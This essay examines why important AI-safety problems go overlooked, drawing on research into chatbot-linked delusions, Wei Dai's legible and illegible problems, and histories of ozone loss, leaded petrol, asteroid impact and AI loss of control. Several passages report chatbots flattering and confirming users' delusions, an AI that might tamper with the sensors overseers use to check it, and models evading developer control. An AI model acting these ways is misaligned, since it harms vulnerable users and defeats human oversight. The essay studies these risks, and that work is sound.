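# Important but overlooked problems in AI: why they go unexamined and how to find them

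## What it means for an important problem to go unnoticed

In August 2023, ChatGPT and similar chatbots had been in wide use for less than a year. That month, the Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard warned in a *Schizophrenia Bulletin* editorial that talking to them could trigger or reinforce delusions (fixed false beliefs that resist evidence) in people prone to psychosis. He had no verified cases. According to Dolan's *ChatGPT psychosis?* (2025), he used imagined ones instead, such as a user convinced that a foreign intelligence agency was spying on him through the chatbot.

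The warning got little attention at first. Dolan reports that the editorial was still drawing only about 100 views a month in May 2025, then drew more than 1,300 in June, during a burst of press stories about users who had lost touch with reality. Research came more slowly. By February 2026, when *AI and mental health* (Petrova, 2026) covered the result, Østergaard's group had searched the health records of psychiatric patients in central Denmark for words such as "chatbot" and "ChatGPT". Among nearly 54,000 patients, they found 38 whose chatbot use seemed to have made their illness worse, according to Aarhus University's *New research*. That number doesn't show how common the harm is, because the search could only find patients whose clinicians had mentioned a chatbot in their notes. The researchers don't claim a causal link either, and *Characterizing the spiral*, a 2026 review of possible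 mechanisms, found no reported case that establishes one. Another 2026 review, *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots*, found seven articles on chatbot-related psychosis, six of them conceptual. Three years after Østergaard described the problem, its size is still unknown, probably in part because so few people have tried to measure it.

A problem is overlooked if it gets far less work than its importance justifies, whatever the reason. Overlooked problems are a concern for AI safety, the field that tries to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, because researchers, companies and governments can only guard against dangers they have noticed and taken seriously. Problems are overlooked for different reasons, and a remedy that addresses one reason may be useless against another.

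### Four ways to overlook a problem

Sometimes nobody has conceived of the problem. Every example is from the past, because anyone who could name a current one would already have conceived of it.

Sometimes a person senses a problem but cannot yet state it. Østergaard told Aarhus University, in *Professor sees urgent need for research on AI chatbots*, that after trying the chatbots himself he had a "gut feeling" that they could be risky for some people. He turned the feeling into an editorial within months. Wei Dai, a longtime writer on AI risk, took much longer to work out a problem of strategy. In *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*, Dai (2025) recalls feeling "inexplicably bad" on hearing that the philosopher Joe Carlsmith was joining the AI company Anthropic to work on alignment, the task of making AI systems pursue the aims people intend. His reaction puzzled him because he had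 repeatedly said that he wanted more philosophers in the field. Eventually he worked out that he wanted more people working on problems that decision-makers do not yet see. He thinks the same considerations had guided his own choice of work for some time without his reasoning them through. In the discussion he added that failing to write such reasoning down is almost as bad as missing it. A commenter replied that the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris had given the core of the argument in different words in a 2023 talk, so it is unclear when someone first stated the idea.

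A problem can also be described in print while few people understand it. This was true of the editorial on delusions for almost two years, though more because hardly anyone read it than because it was difficult. Many people read about other problems, but most of them still can't say what the danger is.

Finally, people may understand a problem and still do nothing. One commenter on Dai's post pointed to Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, which publicly called itself "MechaHitler" in July 2025. About a week later, the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI. This casts doubt on the idea that the right people will act once they understand a problem, though it is only one customer and one incident.

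These conditions overlap, and a problem can pass through all of them, but each calls for a different response. If nobody has thought of the problem, someone has to search for it. If someone vaguely senses it, they have to work it out patiently in writing. A problem that few people understand needs explanation or evidence. If everyone understands it and nobody acts, more explanation will probably achieve little, because the obstacle is incentives or who has the power to decide.

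### Legible and illegible problems

Much of the recent discussion uses two terms that Dai introduced in November 2025. Dai calls a safety problem legible if company leaders and government policymakers find it obvious or can understand it, and so are unlikely to deploy an AI system, or let others deploy it, while the problem looks unsolved to them. One of his examples is a model that helps terrorists build biological weapons on request. An illegible problem is obscure, hard to understand or in a common blind spot, so there is a high risk that the same people will deploy the system, or let others deploy it, without a solution. Dai says legibility is really a spectrum, which he simplifies into two classes.

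Dai's definition of a legible problem combines understanding the problem with holding back deployment because of it. Several readers objected that the first may not lead to the second. They doubted that companies under competitive pressure would wait for a solution to a danger merely because they could see it. Dai replied to one of them that his argument would still hold if "legible" problems were replaced with problems that are actually likely to delay deployment. Another reader noted that a disaster could begin before deployment, while developers are still training or testing a system. Neither objection applies to a narrower definition, under which a problem is legible when a given audience can readily understand it and recognise it as real, whatever that audience then does.

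A problem is always legible *to* a particular audience, which is why one commenter called legibility "a two-place word." Dai's follow-up post, *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize* (2025), names the audiences he has in mind beyond his own online community: AI researchers, funders, company leaders, policymakers and their advisers, and the general public. He expects these groups to share some blind spots, so that a problem leaders cannot see will often lack researchers and money too.

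A problem can be obvious to some people and overlooked by others. In Dai's view, the possibility that a misaligned AI takes control from people is highly legible to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has warned of it for many years, and much less so to policymakers and the public. Specialists also disagree among themselves. Gradual disempowerment is the worry that people could gradually lose their influence as AI systems take over economic and political roles, without any sudden seizure of power. One participant in the discussion observed that some experts find this problem obvious, while others think it disappears once developers can align or control their systems. Some of the people who recognised the problem with chatbots and delusions had no technical training. After 2023, Østergaard heard from many users and especially their relatives, according to Aarhus University.

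Two people can therefore agree that illegible problems deserve more work and still disagree about which problems are illegible. A commenter suggested that this explains much of the dispute between Dai and researchers who study the safety of present-day models. Dai regards most of the problems these researchers work on as already legible. The researchers may well reply that the executives and engineers who build the models do not see those problems.

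### What makes a problem illegible

Two commenters on Dai's post proposed four kinds of illegibility between them, though one said the set might be incomplete. They gave no worked examples, but Dai's list of problems and the chatbot case provide some.

A problem may go unnoticed because it affects only future systems. Dai's list includes the danger that power granted by AI, for instance over space colonies or vast virtual environments, will corrupt the values of the people who hold it. Nobody can test this on a current model, and it has not yet harmed anyone, so people who are used to judging products by their observed faults have no example to examine.

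Or the problem may lie at a great conceptual distance from what the audience already believes. Another entry on Dai's list is metaphilosophy, the study of what philosophical reasoning is and what makes it good. It takes several steps to see what this has to do with AI:

- People may come to rely on AI systems for advice about moral questions and about long-term strategy.
- They cannot check an answer to such a question in the way that a programmer checks code by running it.
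- Developers would therefore need some other account of good reasoning in order to train for it or test for it.
- Philosophers have no agreed account to give them.

Each step is fairly modest, but a listener who drops out at any of them is left with what looks like an academic hobby.

The third kind arises when a wrong assumption about existing systems hides the problem. Someone who thinks of a chatbot as a better search engine has little reason to worry about delusions. People in the early stages of a first psychosis often turn to search engines with questions about what they are experiencing, as the scoping review notes, and a chatbot can take the search engine's place. But developers tune chatbots on feedback from users, and Østergaard argues that this has made chatbots tend to confirm and praise whatever a user tells them. The review also describes an experiment by Yeung and colleagues,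 who simulated users with increasingly delusional thoughts and scored the replies of several chatbots. The chatbots reinforced the delusions to varying degrees, especially when the simulated user only hinted at them. A developer who tested a chatbot only with blatant delusions could therefore easily underestimate the problem.

Finally, a problem may be emotionally or politically inconvenient. Dai lists the difficulty of winning an AI race while bound by concern for catastrophic risk. This difficulty is easy to understand, since precautions take time and a rival who skips them can move faster. But it is unwelcome to any company or government that justifies its own haste by saying that a careful developer should win the race.

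Many problems will fit more than one of these descriptions. For example, a chatbot's tendency to agree with users is hard to notice for anyone who thinks the chatbot is a search engine, and it is awkward for a company that makes money by keeping users in conversation.

### Unawareness and crucial considerations

Unawareness means not having conceived of a possibility. It differs from ordinary uncertainty, in which a person can list the possible outcomes but is unsure how likely each one is. Suppose an official in 2022 is estimating the effects of chatbots on health, and she lists better access to advice, worse advice and no change. If it has never occurred to her that a chatbot might strengthen a delusion, she divides the full 100% probability among the three outcomes on her list and assigns the missing one no probability, not even a low one. Better data on the listed outcomes will not necessarily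 bring the missing one to mind.

Partial unawareness is probably more common. The official might have added "some effect on mental illness" to her list. In a sense those words cover what later happened, but they are too coarse to tell her how bad the outcome would be, or to tell a developer what to test for. (Philosophers also debate whether unawareness undermines any attempt to judge the long-run effects of an action.)

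Some of the things people are unaware of would only add an item to their plans, while others would overturn the plans. The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term *crucial consideration* for the second kind, and the encyclopedia entry *Crucial consideration* traces it to a 2007 article. *Crucial Considerations and Wise Philanthropy* (Bostrom, 2014) explains the term with a hiker who is crossing a forest with a map and a compass. The hiker refines his direction of travel and works out how much water to pour away to lighten his load. Then he notices that the compass's magnet has come loose, so the needle may be pointing anywhere. His careful course corrections are now useless, because they all relied on the needle. A crucial consideration is an idea or fact that, like the loose magnet, calls for a major change of direction rather than an adjustment. It radically changes the expected value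 (the value of each possible outcome, weighted by its probability) of pursuing some high-level goal.

On this definition, most overlooked problems are not crucial considerations. Chatbot developers can test for the risk of delusions, and perhaps fix it, without otherwise changing their business. By contrast, someone who has never heard of the alignment problem might want to speed up the arrival of very powerful AI so that it can protect humanity from other catastrophes. Learning that such a system might not pursue the aims its makers intended could lead her to reverse her plan.

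Bostrom also defines a crucial consideration component, an idea that could matter a great deal, but only when combined with something nobody has found yet. A deliberation ladder is a series of crucial considerations that point in alternating directions. In his example, a citizen decides to vote to help get a better candidate into office, then reflects that a single vote almost never changes the result, then that the result affects so many millions of people that even a tiny chance of changing it justifies voting, and so on through several more reversals. Bostrom sees no reason to think that such a ladder ends where the thinker happens to stop. This should worry anyone who has just found one crucial consideration and is about to act on it.

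### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

People deciding where effort should go often compare problems on three factors, particularly in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources. Importance is how much better things would be if somebody solved the problem. Tractability is how much progress additional effort would bring. Neglectedness is how few people already work on the problem and how little money already goes to it. Neglectedness counts in a problem's favour because the first people to work on something can usually make the easiest gains, so one more researcher tends to add more to a team of five than to a field of five thousand.

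The fact that few people work on a problem does not show that it is important. People may have left it alone because the danger is not real, or because somebody will solve it anyway in the ordinary course of business. One commenter on Dai's post supported publishing lists of neglected alignment problems, but suspected that many of the entries would be "neglected for good reason". The same commenter argued that most of Dai's philosophical problems could wait until after someone has built artificial general intelligence (a system that can match people at most intellectual work), provided that the system is corrigible, meaning that it lets people correct it. But the commenter conceded that somebody would have to decide when and how to correct the system, and that public pressure could push it from right answers to wrong ones. Postponing the philosophical problems is therefore risky too, though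 this does not show that they are urgent.

The commenter also suggested that legibility may track importance fairly well, in which case a search for obscure problems would draw scarce talent away from urgent ones. Concrete examples would help settle the question, but Dai at first declined to give any in his post, arguing that most readers would fail to understand an illegible problem or would dismiss it as unreal. He is probably right. But readers would respond to a mistaken idea in the same way, and its author could give the same explanation, so readers' indifference to a problem is very weak evidence that it matters.

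## Four dangers that were long overlooked

Ozone loss, leaded petrol, asteroid impact and the loss of human control over AI all received little attention for years before governments took them seriously. The last column below counts the years from the first clear warning to the first large-scale limit or programme. Some of the dates are judgement calls. For example, in a letter to a newspaper in 1863, the novelist Samuel Butler imagined machines ruling over people. Counting that as a clear warning would make the delay for AI much longer.

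| Danger | First sign | First clear statement | What made it visible | First official response | First large-scale limit or programme | Years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone loss | 1970, warning about nitrogen | 1974 | Antarctic measurements, 1985 | US aerosol ban, 1978 | Montreal Protocol, 1987 | 13 |
| Leaded petrol | Antiquity, lead as a poison | 1922 | Factory deaths, 1924; Patterson's measurements, 1965 | New York sales ban, 1924 | US limits, 1973 | 51 |
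| Asteroid impact | 1908, explosion over Siberia | 1980 | Comet strikes Jupiter, 1994 | NASA survey proposal, 1992 | NASA search target, 1998 | 18 |
| Loss of control over AI | 1863, Butler's letter | 1951 | Chatbots and the extinction statement, 2022–23 | Bletchley summit, 2023 | EU and California rules, 2025 (partial) | 74 |

### Ozone loss

Ozone high in the atmosphere absorbs much of the Sun's harmful ultraviolet light. In 1970 the chemist Paul Crutzen warned that nitrogen compounds from human activity could rise into the stratosphere and destroy the ozone there. A US government study reported in 1974 that the effect might be serious and recommended further investigation, according to IGSD's *How Montreal Protocol Applied Precautionary Principle* (2021).

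That same year Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, identified a different threat. Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, were the gases that pushed the contents out of spray cans and cooled refrigerators. They are chemically inert, which made them useful but also meant that nothing in the lower atmosphere would remove them. Molina and Rowland estimated that they would last for 40 to 150 years, long enough to drift up to a height where ultraviolet light breaks off their chlorine atoms. Two reactions then follow:

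- Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂ (a chlorine atom destroys an ozone molecule)
- ClO + O → Cl + O₂ (the chlorine atom comes free again)

Because the chlorine survives, a single atom can destroy many ozone molecules. The gases take time to rise, so the damage could keep growing for some time after people cut emissions. Molina and Rowland had calculated only reactions between gases. They noted that almost nothing was known about how chlorine reacts on solid particles in the stratosphere, and those reactions turned out to be very important.

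CFC manufacturers objected that this was an unproven hypothesis and that nobody had measured any loss of ozone, but governments acted anyway. The United States banned CFCs as aerosol propellants in 1978, the European Community adopted a voluntary limit on production in 1979, and the UN Environment Programme set up a group to draft a treaty in 1981, according to the University of Leicester's *Ozone and CFC's*. So by the early 1980s ozone loss was a recognised problem, and governments had adopted modest policies to address it.

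Almost everyone had missed how large the ozone loss would be and where it would happen. Bhartia and McPeters (2018) recall in *The discovery of the Antarctic Ozone Hole* that scientists expected to see the loss first at a height of about 40 kilometres, where there is little ozone to lose, and expected total ozone to fall by only about 1% per decade. Some of these forecasts came from models of a single latitude, 30° north, which people often accepted by default as estimates for the whole planet. Farman, Gardiner and Shanklin (1985) criticised that habit in the opening lines of *Large losses of total ozone in Antarctica reveal seasonal ClOx/NOx interaction*, then reported what they had found at Halley, a British research station in Antarctica.

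British scientists had measured ozone at Halley since the 1950s. By 1984 the spring ozone layer there was only about two-thirds as thick as in earlier decades. Jonathan Shanklin, who had worked through the figures, did not at first see how important they were. UKRI's *The story behind the discovery of the ozone hole* quotes him as thinking the decline was "perhaps peculiar to Antarctica, and only of scientific interest."

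### The satellite readings that NASA supposedly threw away

NASA satellites had been measuring Antarctic ozone throughout this period, but a small British team published first. Richard McPeters of NASA called it a myth that the agency's software had rejected the low readings as errors and that nobody looked at them until the British paper appeared. He blamed this popular story on a colleague who had given a wrong answer in a television interview. The statistician Friedrich Pukelsheim had asked NASA about the story after repeatedly hearing it from colleagues, none of whom could supply any facts. He published McPeters's reply in a letter to a statistics bulletin, *Robustness of Statistical Gossip and the Antarctic Ozone Hole* (Pukelsheim, 1990).

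McPeters and his fellow NASA scientist Pawan Bhartia describe the events as follows:

1. The software marked any value below 180 Dobson units (the standard measure of how much ozone lies overhead) as possibly wrong, and kept the data. No reliable instrument had recorded so low a value before 1983.
2. Processing ran about nine months behind, so the team did not reach the readings for October 1983 until June or July 1984. They noticed a sudden jump in the number of marked values.
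3. To rule out a faulty instrument, they compared the readings with the only ground station whose data they had, at the South Pole. It showed about 300 units, which was normal.
4. The South Pole figures were wrong. Someone had taken the measurements on the wrong wavelengths, and the station later withdrew them.
5. New South Pole data in October 1984 agreed with the satellite. In December the team submitted a summary to a conference that would take place in Prague the following August.
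6. The British paper came out in May 1985.

Both men belonged to the team whose reputation was at stake, so their account should be treated with some caution. Joe Farman, who led the British work, gave a different account in a recorded interview, saying that as much as seventy per cent of the October data carried a warning mark and no one was looking at it. But the conference summary exists, and the climate scientist Gavin Schmidt (2017), in *What did NASA know? and when did they know it?*, sides with NASA on the main point after going through the documents. The myth is partly true, because the processing method relied on a set of standard ozone profiles, none of them below 200 units, and could not handle a much thinner layer until the team extended the set.

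The documents also reveal a more mundane obstacle, poor communication. In October 1983 Shanklin wrote to a NASA centre in Virginia, which ran balloons and rockets, to ask whether satellites could confirm his low values. A manager forwarded the letter to a colleague, but there is no record that anyone passed it to the satellite team in Maryland, which in any case had not yet processed the relevant data. Halley did not send its data to the international archive that NASA used for checking. Shigeru Chubachi of the Japan Meteorological Agency had seen very low ozone at a Japanese Antarctic station in 1982 and reported it at a conference in 1984, but scientists recognised its full significance only after the British paper, according to NOAA's *Defining the Threat to the Ozone Layer*. Three groups each had part of the evidence, but for more than a year they failed to put it together. Schmidt blames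 poor communication more than overconfidence in software, and the dates lead me to agree.

Bhartia and McPeters doubt that the ozone hole directly influenced the signing of the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that limited CFCs, although it gets much of the credit. Plans to phase out the chemicals were already under way, and twenty nations had signed a framework treaty in March 1985, two months before the British paper. In their view the hole mattered more after the signing, when satellite maps of it helped the public and politicians accept the end of a profitable and useful product. Negotiators also lacked a full explanation of the hole during the talks. In 1985 and 1986 some scientists still thought that air movements or the solar cycle might be responsible. Research flights in 1987 established that the cause was chlorine, which reacts on the surfaces of polar clouds. Molina and Rowland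 had been unable to include these particle reactions in their 1974 work.

### Leaded petrol

In the early 1920s, Thomas Midgley, the chemist who later invented CFCs, was looking for a way to stop General Motors' new engines from "knocking" (igniting fuel too early). He did it by adding a lead compound, tetraethyl lead, to petrol. People had known for some two thousand years that lead is poisonous, but they didn't know whether small amounts from exhaust pipes would harm the public.

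In 1922 Mansfield Clark, a chemistry professor, warned the US Public Health Service that lead dust from leaded petrol would probably hang low over busy streets. The Surgeon General, who headed the service, asked the company whether it had considered this. Midgley replied that it had given the question "very serious consideration", although it had no experimental data, and that the average street would probably be free of detectable lead. Needleman and Gee point out in *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'* that companies often present a lack of evidence of harm as evidence of no harm.

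The company then paid the government's Bureau of Mines to run animal tests, on condition that the company could approve the reports before publication. The bureau's staff had to write "ethyl" in place of "lead", even in internal letters. In October 1924 a worker at a plant in New Jersey began to hallucinate and died within days. Four more died there that week, and 35 others had severe symptoms. New York banned the fuel. The day after the fifth death, the bureau reported that its animal tests had found no risk to the public.

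The Surgeon General called a conference for May 1925. Industry representatives said that the dead men had been careless and that streets were nothing like factories. Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, predicted that the poisoning would build up so gradually that nearly everyone would be using leaded petrol before the public or the government noticed. Several doctors wanted the companies to prove the fuel safe before selling it. Frank Howard of the Ethyl Corporation, which made the additive, called it an "apparent gift of God" and asked whether the country should give it up because some animals had died in some experiments. By the end of the day, the doctors were expected to prove that the fuel was dangerous.

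At least one participant already understood the danger, so explaining lead poisoning to him more clearly would have achieved nothing. A week before the conference, Emery Hayhurst of the Ohio health department wrote privately that he agreed with a colleague who wanted lead kept out of public use. But he feared that such restrictions would stop progress, and in public he declared the fuel safe. He was also a paid consultant to Ethyl, which few people knew.

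A committee of scientists then had seven months to study 252 drivers, garage workers and factory hands. It found no good grounds for a ban, but warned that longer exposure might cause chronic disease and urged the government to continue the research. The government never did. For the next 40 years the Ethyl Corporation and General Motors conducted and funded all the studies of the additive, according to Needleman and Gee.

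Most of the money went to Robert Kehoe, a toxicologist whose laboratory the companies had founded. Kehoe measured lead in workers who handled the additive and compared them with workers in the same plant who did not. Both groups had lead in their bodies, so he concluded that lead was a normal part of the human body and could not be very harmful at those levels. Critics objected that everyone in the plant was breathing the fumes. Kehoe accepted the point and looked for unexposed people in a farming village outside Mexico City, but he found lead in the villagers too. They cooked in and ate from lead-glazed pottery, as *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe* (Needleman, 1998) explains. Both comparisons failed to show lead's effects because the control groups had also been exposed to it.

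Clair Patterson, a geochemist at the California Institute of Technology, was measuring lead isotopes (forms of lead with different atomic weights) to work out the age of the Earth, but stray lead kept contaminating his samples. He built an exceptionally clean laboratory to keep it out, then began to wonder where it came from. He tested material that modern pollution should barely have touched, including Greenland ice, ancient mummies and tuna from the deep Pacific. His results implied that people carried far more lead than their distant ancestors had. Needleman gives the increase as 100 times, but he and Gee later gave it as 600 times, so the exact figure is uncertain. Either figure would mean that the lead levels Kehoe had called normal were common but far above natural levels.

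Patterson published this argument in 1965. The journal had asked Kehoe to review the paper, and he recommended printing it so that others could demolish it. Representatives of Ethyl offered Patterson research money, which he took as an attempt to buy him. He refused, and afterwards lost contracts with the Public Health Service and the American Petroleum Institute. At Senate hearings in 1966, Kehoe said that he had "more experience in this field than anyone else alive." This was probably true, since hardly anyone else had received funding to work in it. Patterson testified a week later that health agencies should not rely on the industry's data.

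Even then his measurements did not settle the matter. When the National Academy of Sciences reviewed airborne lead for the government in 1972, it left Patterson off the committee, let industry scientists write parts of the draft, and found no evidence of harm at low levels. Catalytic converters helped to break the deadlock. General Motors had sold its share of Ethyl in 1962, and in 1970 it announced that it would fit converters to its new cars to meet clean-air rules. Lead ruins the platinum in a converter, so the company that had introduced leaded petrol now needed it to be withdrawn. In 1973 the Environmental Protection Agency ordered a gradual reduction, with health as a separate ground in case somebody later found a substitute for platinum. The average level of lead in American children's blood fell from 15 micrograms per decilitre in 1978 to 3.6 by the late 1990s. In July 2021, 99 years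 after Clark's letter, Algeria became the last country to stop selling leaded petrol for cars (UN Environment Programme, 2021, *Era of leaded petrol over*).

### Asteroid impact

In 1908 an object from space exploded over Siberia and flattened a huge area of forest. Hardly anyone lived there, and the first scientific expedition reached the site almost two decades later. A few astronomers understood the danger from such objects by mid-century, but most geologists had learned to explain the Earth's history through slow processes and distrusted explanations that involved catastrophes.

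The evidence that changed this came from research on something else. The geologist Walter Alvarez wanted to know how long a thin layer of clay in Italy, from the time when the dinosaurs died out, had taken to form. His father Luis, a physicist, suggested measuring its iridium, a metal that is rare in the Earth's crust but falls slowly to Earth in cosmic dust. More iridium would mean that the clay had taken longer to form. With the chemists Frank Asaro and Helen Michel, they found about 30 times the expected amount, too much for any plausible length of time, and then found a similar excess in Denmark and New Zealand. In 1980 they proposed that an asteroid about ten kilometres wide had hit the Earth and thrown up dust that blocked the sunlight, killing off much of life.

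Many palaeontologists rejected the idea. Some thought the dinosaurs had been in decline long before, and others blamed volcanoes. But other laboratories could test rocks of the same age for iridium, and many did. In 1991 geologists identified a buried crater of the right age in Mexico, about 180 kilometres across.

Knowing about an impact 66 million years ago was not enough to make governments search for other objects that might hit the Earth. A NASA working group proposed a systematic search in 1992, but little came of it at first. In July 1994 astronomers around the world watched fragments of the comet Shoemaker–Levy 9 hit Jupiter and leave dark marks, some as large as the Earth. Congress soon pressed NASA for a plan, and in 1998 NASA undertook to find 90% of the near-Earth asteroids more than a kilometre wide within ten years. It reached that target a few years late, around 2011. In 2005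 Congress added a harder target, to find 90% of those at least 140 metres wide by the end of 2020. By that deadline NASA had found only about 40%. Objects of that size could destroy a region but would be unlikely to end civilisation, so the survey has dealt with the worst of the danger first.

### Loss of human control over AI

The computing pioneer Alan Turing told an audience in 1951 that thinking machines would probably soon outstrip human abilities, and that people should at some stage expect them to take control. In 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener wrote that a machine may act too fast for people to intervene, so they had better be sure that the purpose they give it is the one they really want. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual task could also design better machines, which could design better ones still. He thought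 the first such machine would be the last invention people needed to make, if it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

One of Wiener's examples was a checkers program that learned from experience. Its creator, Arthur Samuel, replied in the same journal a few months later. He argued that machines have no will of their own and that whatever comes out of them follows from what people put in. This doesn't quite answer Wiener's objection, which was that people might put in the wrong thing. But computers of the time were so limited that few readers had a practical reason to care who was right.

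For the next few decades the idea had few advocates. In 2000 the self-taught researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the organisation that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, at first to build superhuman AI quickly, but within a few years he came to see it as dangerous. Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005. Most mainstream researchers thought the danger was remote. A panel convened by the leading American AI society in 2008 and 2009 reported general scepticism about a large-scale loss of control. After Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the argument to a much wider audience, the AI researcher Andrew Ng compared such concerns to worrying about overpopulation on Mars.

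ChatGPT, released in November 2022, made that comparison harder to sustain. It let millions of people see how capable AI systems had become, though it did not show that people would lose control of them. In May 2023 hundreds of researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The signers included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited scientists in the field, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. That November, 28 countries and the European Union acknowledged problems of control in a joint declaration at Bletchley Park in England.

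The European Union's code of practice for the most capable general-purpose models lists loss of control among the risks that developers should assess. A California law in force since January 2026 defines catastrophic risk to include a model evading its developer's control, and requires large developers to publish how they manage such risks. No treaty sets a common limit like the one the Montreal Protocol set for CFCs. Several prominent researchers still reject the danger altogether, so unlike the other three dangers, this one may turn out to be a false alarm.

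### What turned each into a recognised problem

Measurements mattered most in the cases of ozone and lead, where a bad baseline had earlier hidden the problem. NASA compared its correct readings with those from a faulty station, and Kehoe compared exposed workers with other exposed workers. Both comparisons were sensible precautions in principle, but they made something alarming look normal. Anyone who dismisses an odd result because it disagrees with a reference should probably check how reliable the reference is.

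Vivid events have a more mixed record. They help when they resemble the danger that people need to understand. The comet gave Congress a visible example of the danger, and the maps of the ozone hole helped win support for a phase-out that governments were already planning. The deaths in 1924 were at least as vivid, with newspaper pictures of workers in straitjackets, but they led only to a temporary halt in sales. They may even have misled people by drawing attention to massive doses in factories when the larger danger was small doses in the street.

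Early on, it helped to have a mechanism that others could check. Chemists could test Molina and Rowland's reactions in a laboratory, which is probably why the United States acted on aerosols years before anyone had seen a hole in the ozone layer. Nobody could test Good's mechanism for AI in 1965, because they had no machine to test it on. This may explain much of why the response took four years for CFCs and several decades for AI, although CFC spray cans were also much easier to give up than computers.

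All four stories have persistent advocates, but they seldom won by argument alone. Patterson had his measurements, and eventually the catalytic converter unexpectedly helped his case. The people who warned about AI spent two decades developing their case before AI products made others listen. Their earlier work still mattered, because by 2023 anyone newly worried could draw on existing books, researchers and vocabulary.

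Few of these discoveries came from people who were looking for a danger. Patterson was dating the Earth, the Alvarezes were measuring how long a layer of clay took to form, and the scientists at Halley had begun measuring ozone long before anyone suspected CFCs. They all measured carefully and followed up results that did not fit. These cases suggest that basic research can reveal overlooked dangers. They are rather discouraging for anyone who hopes to find such problems on purpose, although four cases are far too few to show that deliberate searches fail.

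### The cases missing from the list

All four dangers are on this list because somebody eventually noticed them. Problems that nobody has noticed leave no history to study, and historians seldom write about warnings that came to nothing. This selection distorts both the comparison and the delays. If measurements and vivid events are what bring a danger to light, a list of recognized dangers will be full of both, and readers can't tell from it how many equally serious problems had neither. The delays are probably shorter than those for overlooked problems in general, because the longest ones have not ended yet.

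The people who tell these stories also tend to have taken part in them. *Late lessons from early warnings*, the European Environment Agency's collection of such histories, describes many warnings that authorities clearly ignored. The agency acknowledges that most of the case authors were active participants in the events. Farman wrote the chapter on CFCs. Needleman knew Patterson and plainly admired him. This does not make their accounts wrong, but people who were right early may remember their opponents as more foolish than they seemed at the time.

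The number of people who independently discover a problem is a rough clue to whether similar problems have been missed. British, Japanese and American groups all detected the Antarctic ozone losses within about two years of one another, and Schmidt argues that if Farman had not reported them, somebody else soon would have. By contrast, for some forty years almost everyone who studied lead worked from the same contaminated baseline, and a geologist with an unusually clean laboratory exposed the error. A problem that several groups find at once was probably going to surface anyway, but a single outsider finding one by accident suggests that there were others like it that nobody found.

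## Why researchers overlook important problems

Researchers should be among the first to notice a problem, but with leaded petrol they mostly were not, partly because of industry funding. Researchers without such funding also leave important questions unstudied, and sociologists of science have measured some of the reasons.

### Searching where the light is

The streetlight effect is the habit of searching where searching is easy instead of where the answer is likely to be. The name comes from an old joke about a drunk who lost his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because that is where the light is. Wentworth (2024), in *The Field of AI Alignment*, claims that this habit has taken over alignment research, so that most people in the field work on easy problems and few work on those that could decide whether humanity survives. He takes this claim as given, referring doubters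 to earlier posts, and offers two explanations of how it could have happened.

The first is a selection model. Two graduates, Alice and Bob, each spend a few months on a problem. Alice picks eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows when people can't check for themselves. Bob picks debate, a proposal to have AI systems argue against each other in front of a human judge.

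1. Alice comes to understand why her problem is hard and correctly concludes that she is getting nowhere. Bob produces some small but tangible results.
2. Alice moves to policy work. If she had stayed, she might have burned out, or her funders might have noticed the lack of results and stopped paying her.
3. Bob carries on, and his funders keep funding him. They can see that he is making progress on something, but can't easily see whether it will ever help.
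4. After many such careers, most of the people left in the field are working on problems like Bob's.

The model doesn't require anyone to be lazy or dishonest. Wentworth suspects that AI companies choose their safety experts in a similar way, favouring those whose views are easiest to reconcile with racing ahead. He concedes that the easy problems could turn out to be the right ones. The model would explain streetlighting if it is happening, but it isn't evidence that it is.

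The second explanation is about individual psychology. Carol is also studying how to elicit latent knowledge, and she notices that an AI system might tamper with the sensors people use to check on it. In the worst case, nobody could detect a failure, so nobody could learn from it. She wonders whether she could solve the problem without trusting the sensors at all, but she sees nowhere to start, and within seconds she flinches and goes back to something easier. She may later justify this by saying that a simplified version is still useful progress, or that near-term AI systems will be able to solve the rest. Wentworth thinks that most often she never asks herself whether the easier work is justified, because the people around her treat it as useful. Arguing her out of one justification achieves little, since she will find another.

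He concludes that the field should recruit people who can see how to start on the hard problems, which he thinks takes roughly the skill of a physicist a few years past a doctorate. He blames the shortage of such people on recruitment through university effective altruism clubs.

The flinching model is much harder to test than the selection model, because Wentworth could say that anyone who disagrees with him about which problems are hard and central has flinched. He apologises in the post for being unfair to the researchers he describes, but a later reviewer still called this kind of argument "armchair psychologizing".

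### The case for easier problems

One commenter replied that much of what Wentworth calls streetlighting is a sensible preference for problems on which people can make progress. Theorists' published lists of the hard parts of alignment differ, so most of them must be at least partly wrong, and a researcher who refuses to be diverted may spend years on an irrelevant problem or a doomed approach. The commenter guessed that such stubbornness had historically done about as much harm as streetlighting. The main example was decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose, which the commenter roughly estimated once took up 30% of alignment researchers' time. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute apparently concentrated on it partly because it could hire people for that problem most easily, which would make this highly abstract agenda an example of streetlighting too.

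The same commenter defended Carol on the grounds that mathematicians and engineers routinely solve a simplified version of a problem first, which is fine as long as somebody eventually solves the hard version. Dozens of people with doctorates in physics or machine learning already work on alignment. If Wentworth is right that most of the field is streetlighting, most of them presumably are too, so recruiting more people like them will not fix the problem. The commenter would rather change the incentives, for example by paying more to researchers whose results conferences do not recognise.

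A second commenter held nearly the opposite view to Wentworth's. Early arguments about AI risk relied on analogies with evolution and on idealised agents, sometimes with unlimited computing power. The neural networks that began to succeed in the mid-2010s have finite computing power, and researchers can examine how they work inside. The commenter thought the move to experiments was a sound response to a new kind of system, and that the field's worst mistake was making it too late. In the commenter's view, theory had lasted because it is fun, and because people who had entered the field through those early arguments didn't want to write off years of work. This explanation also involves selection and flinching, but here it is the theorists who flinch.

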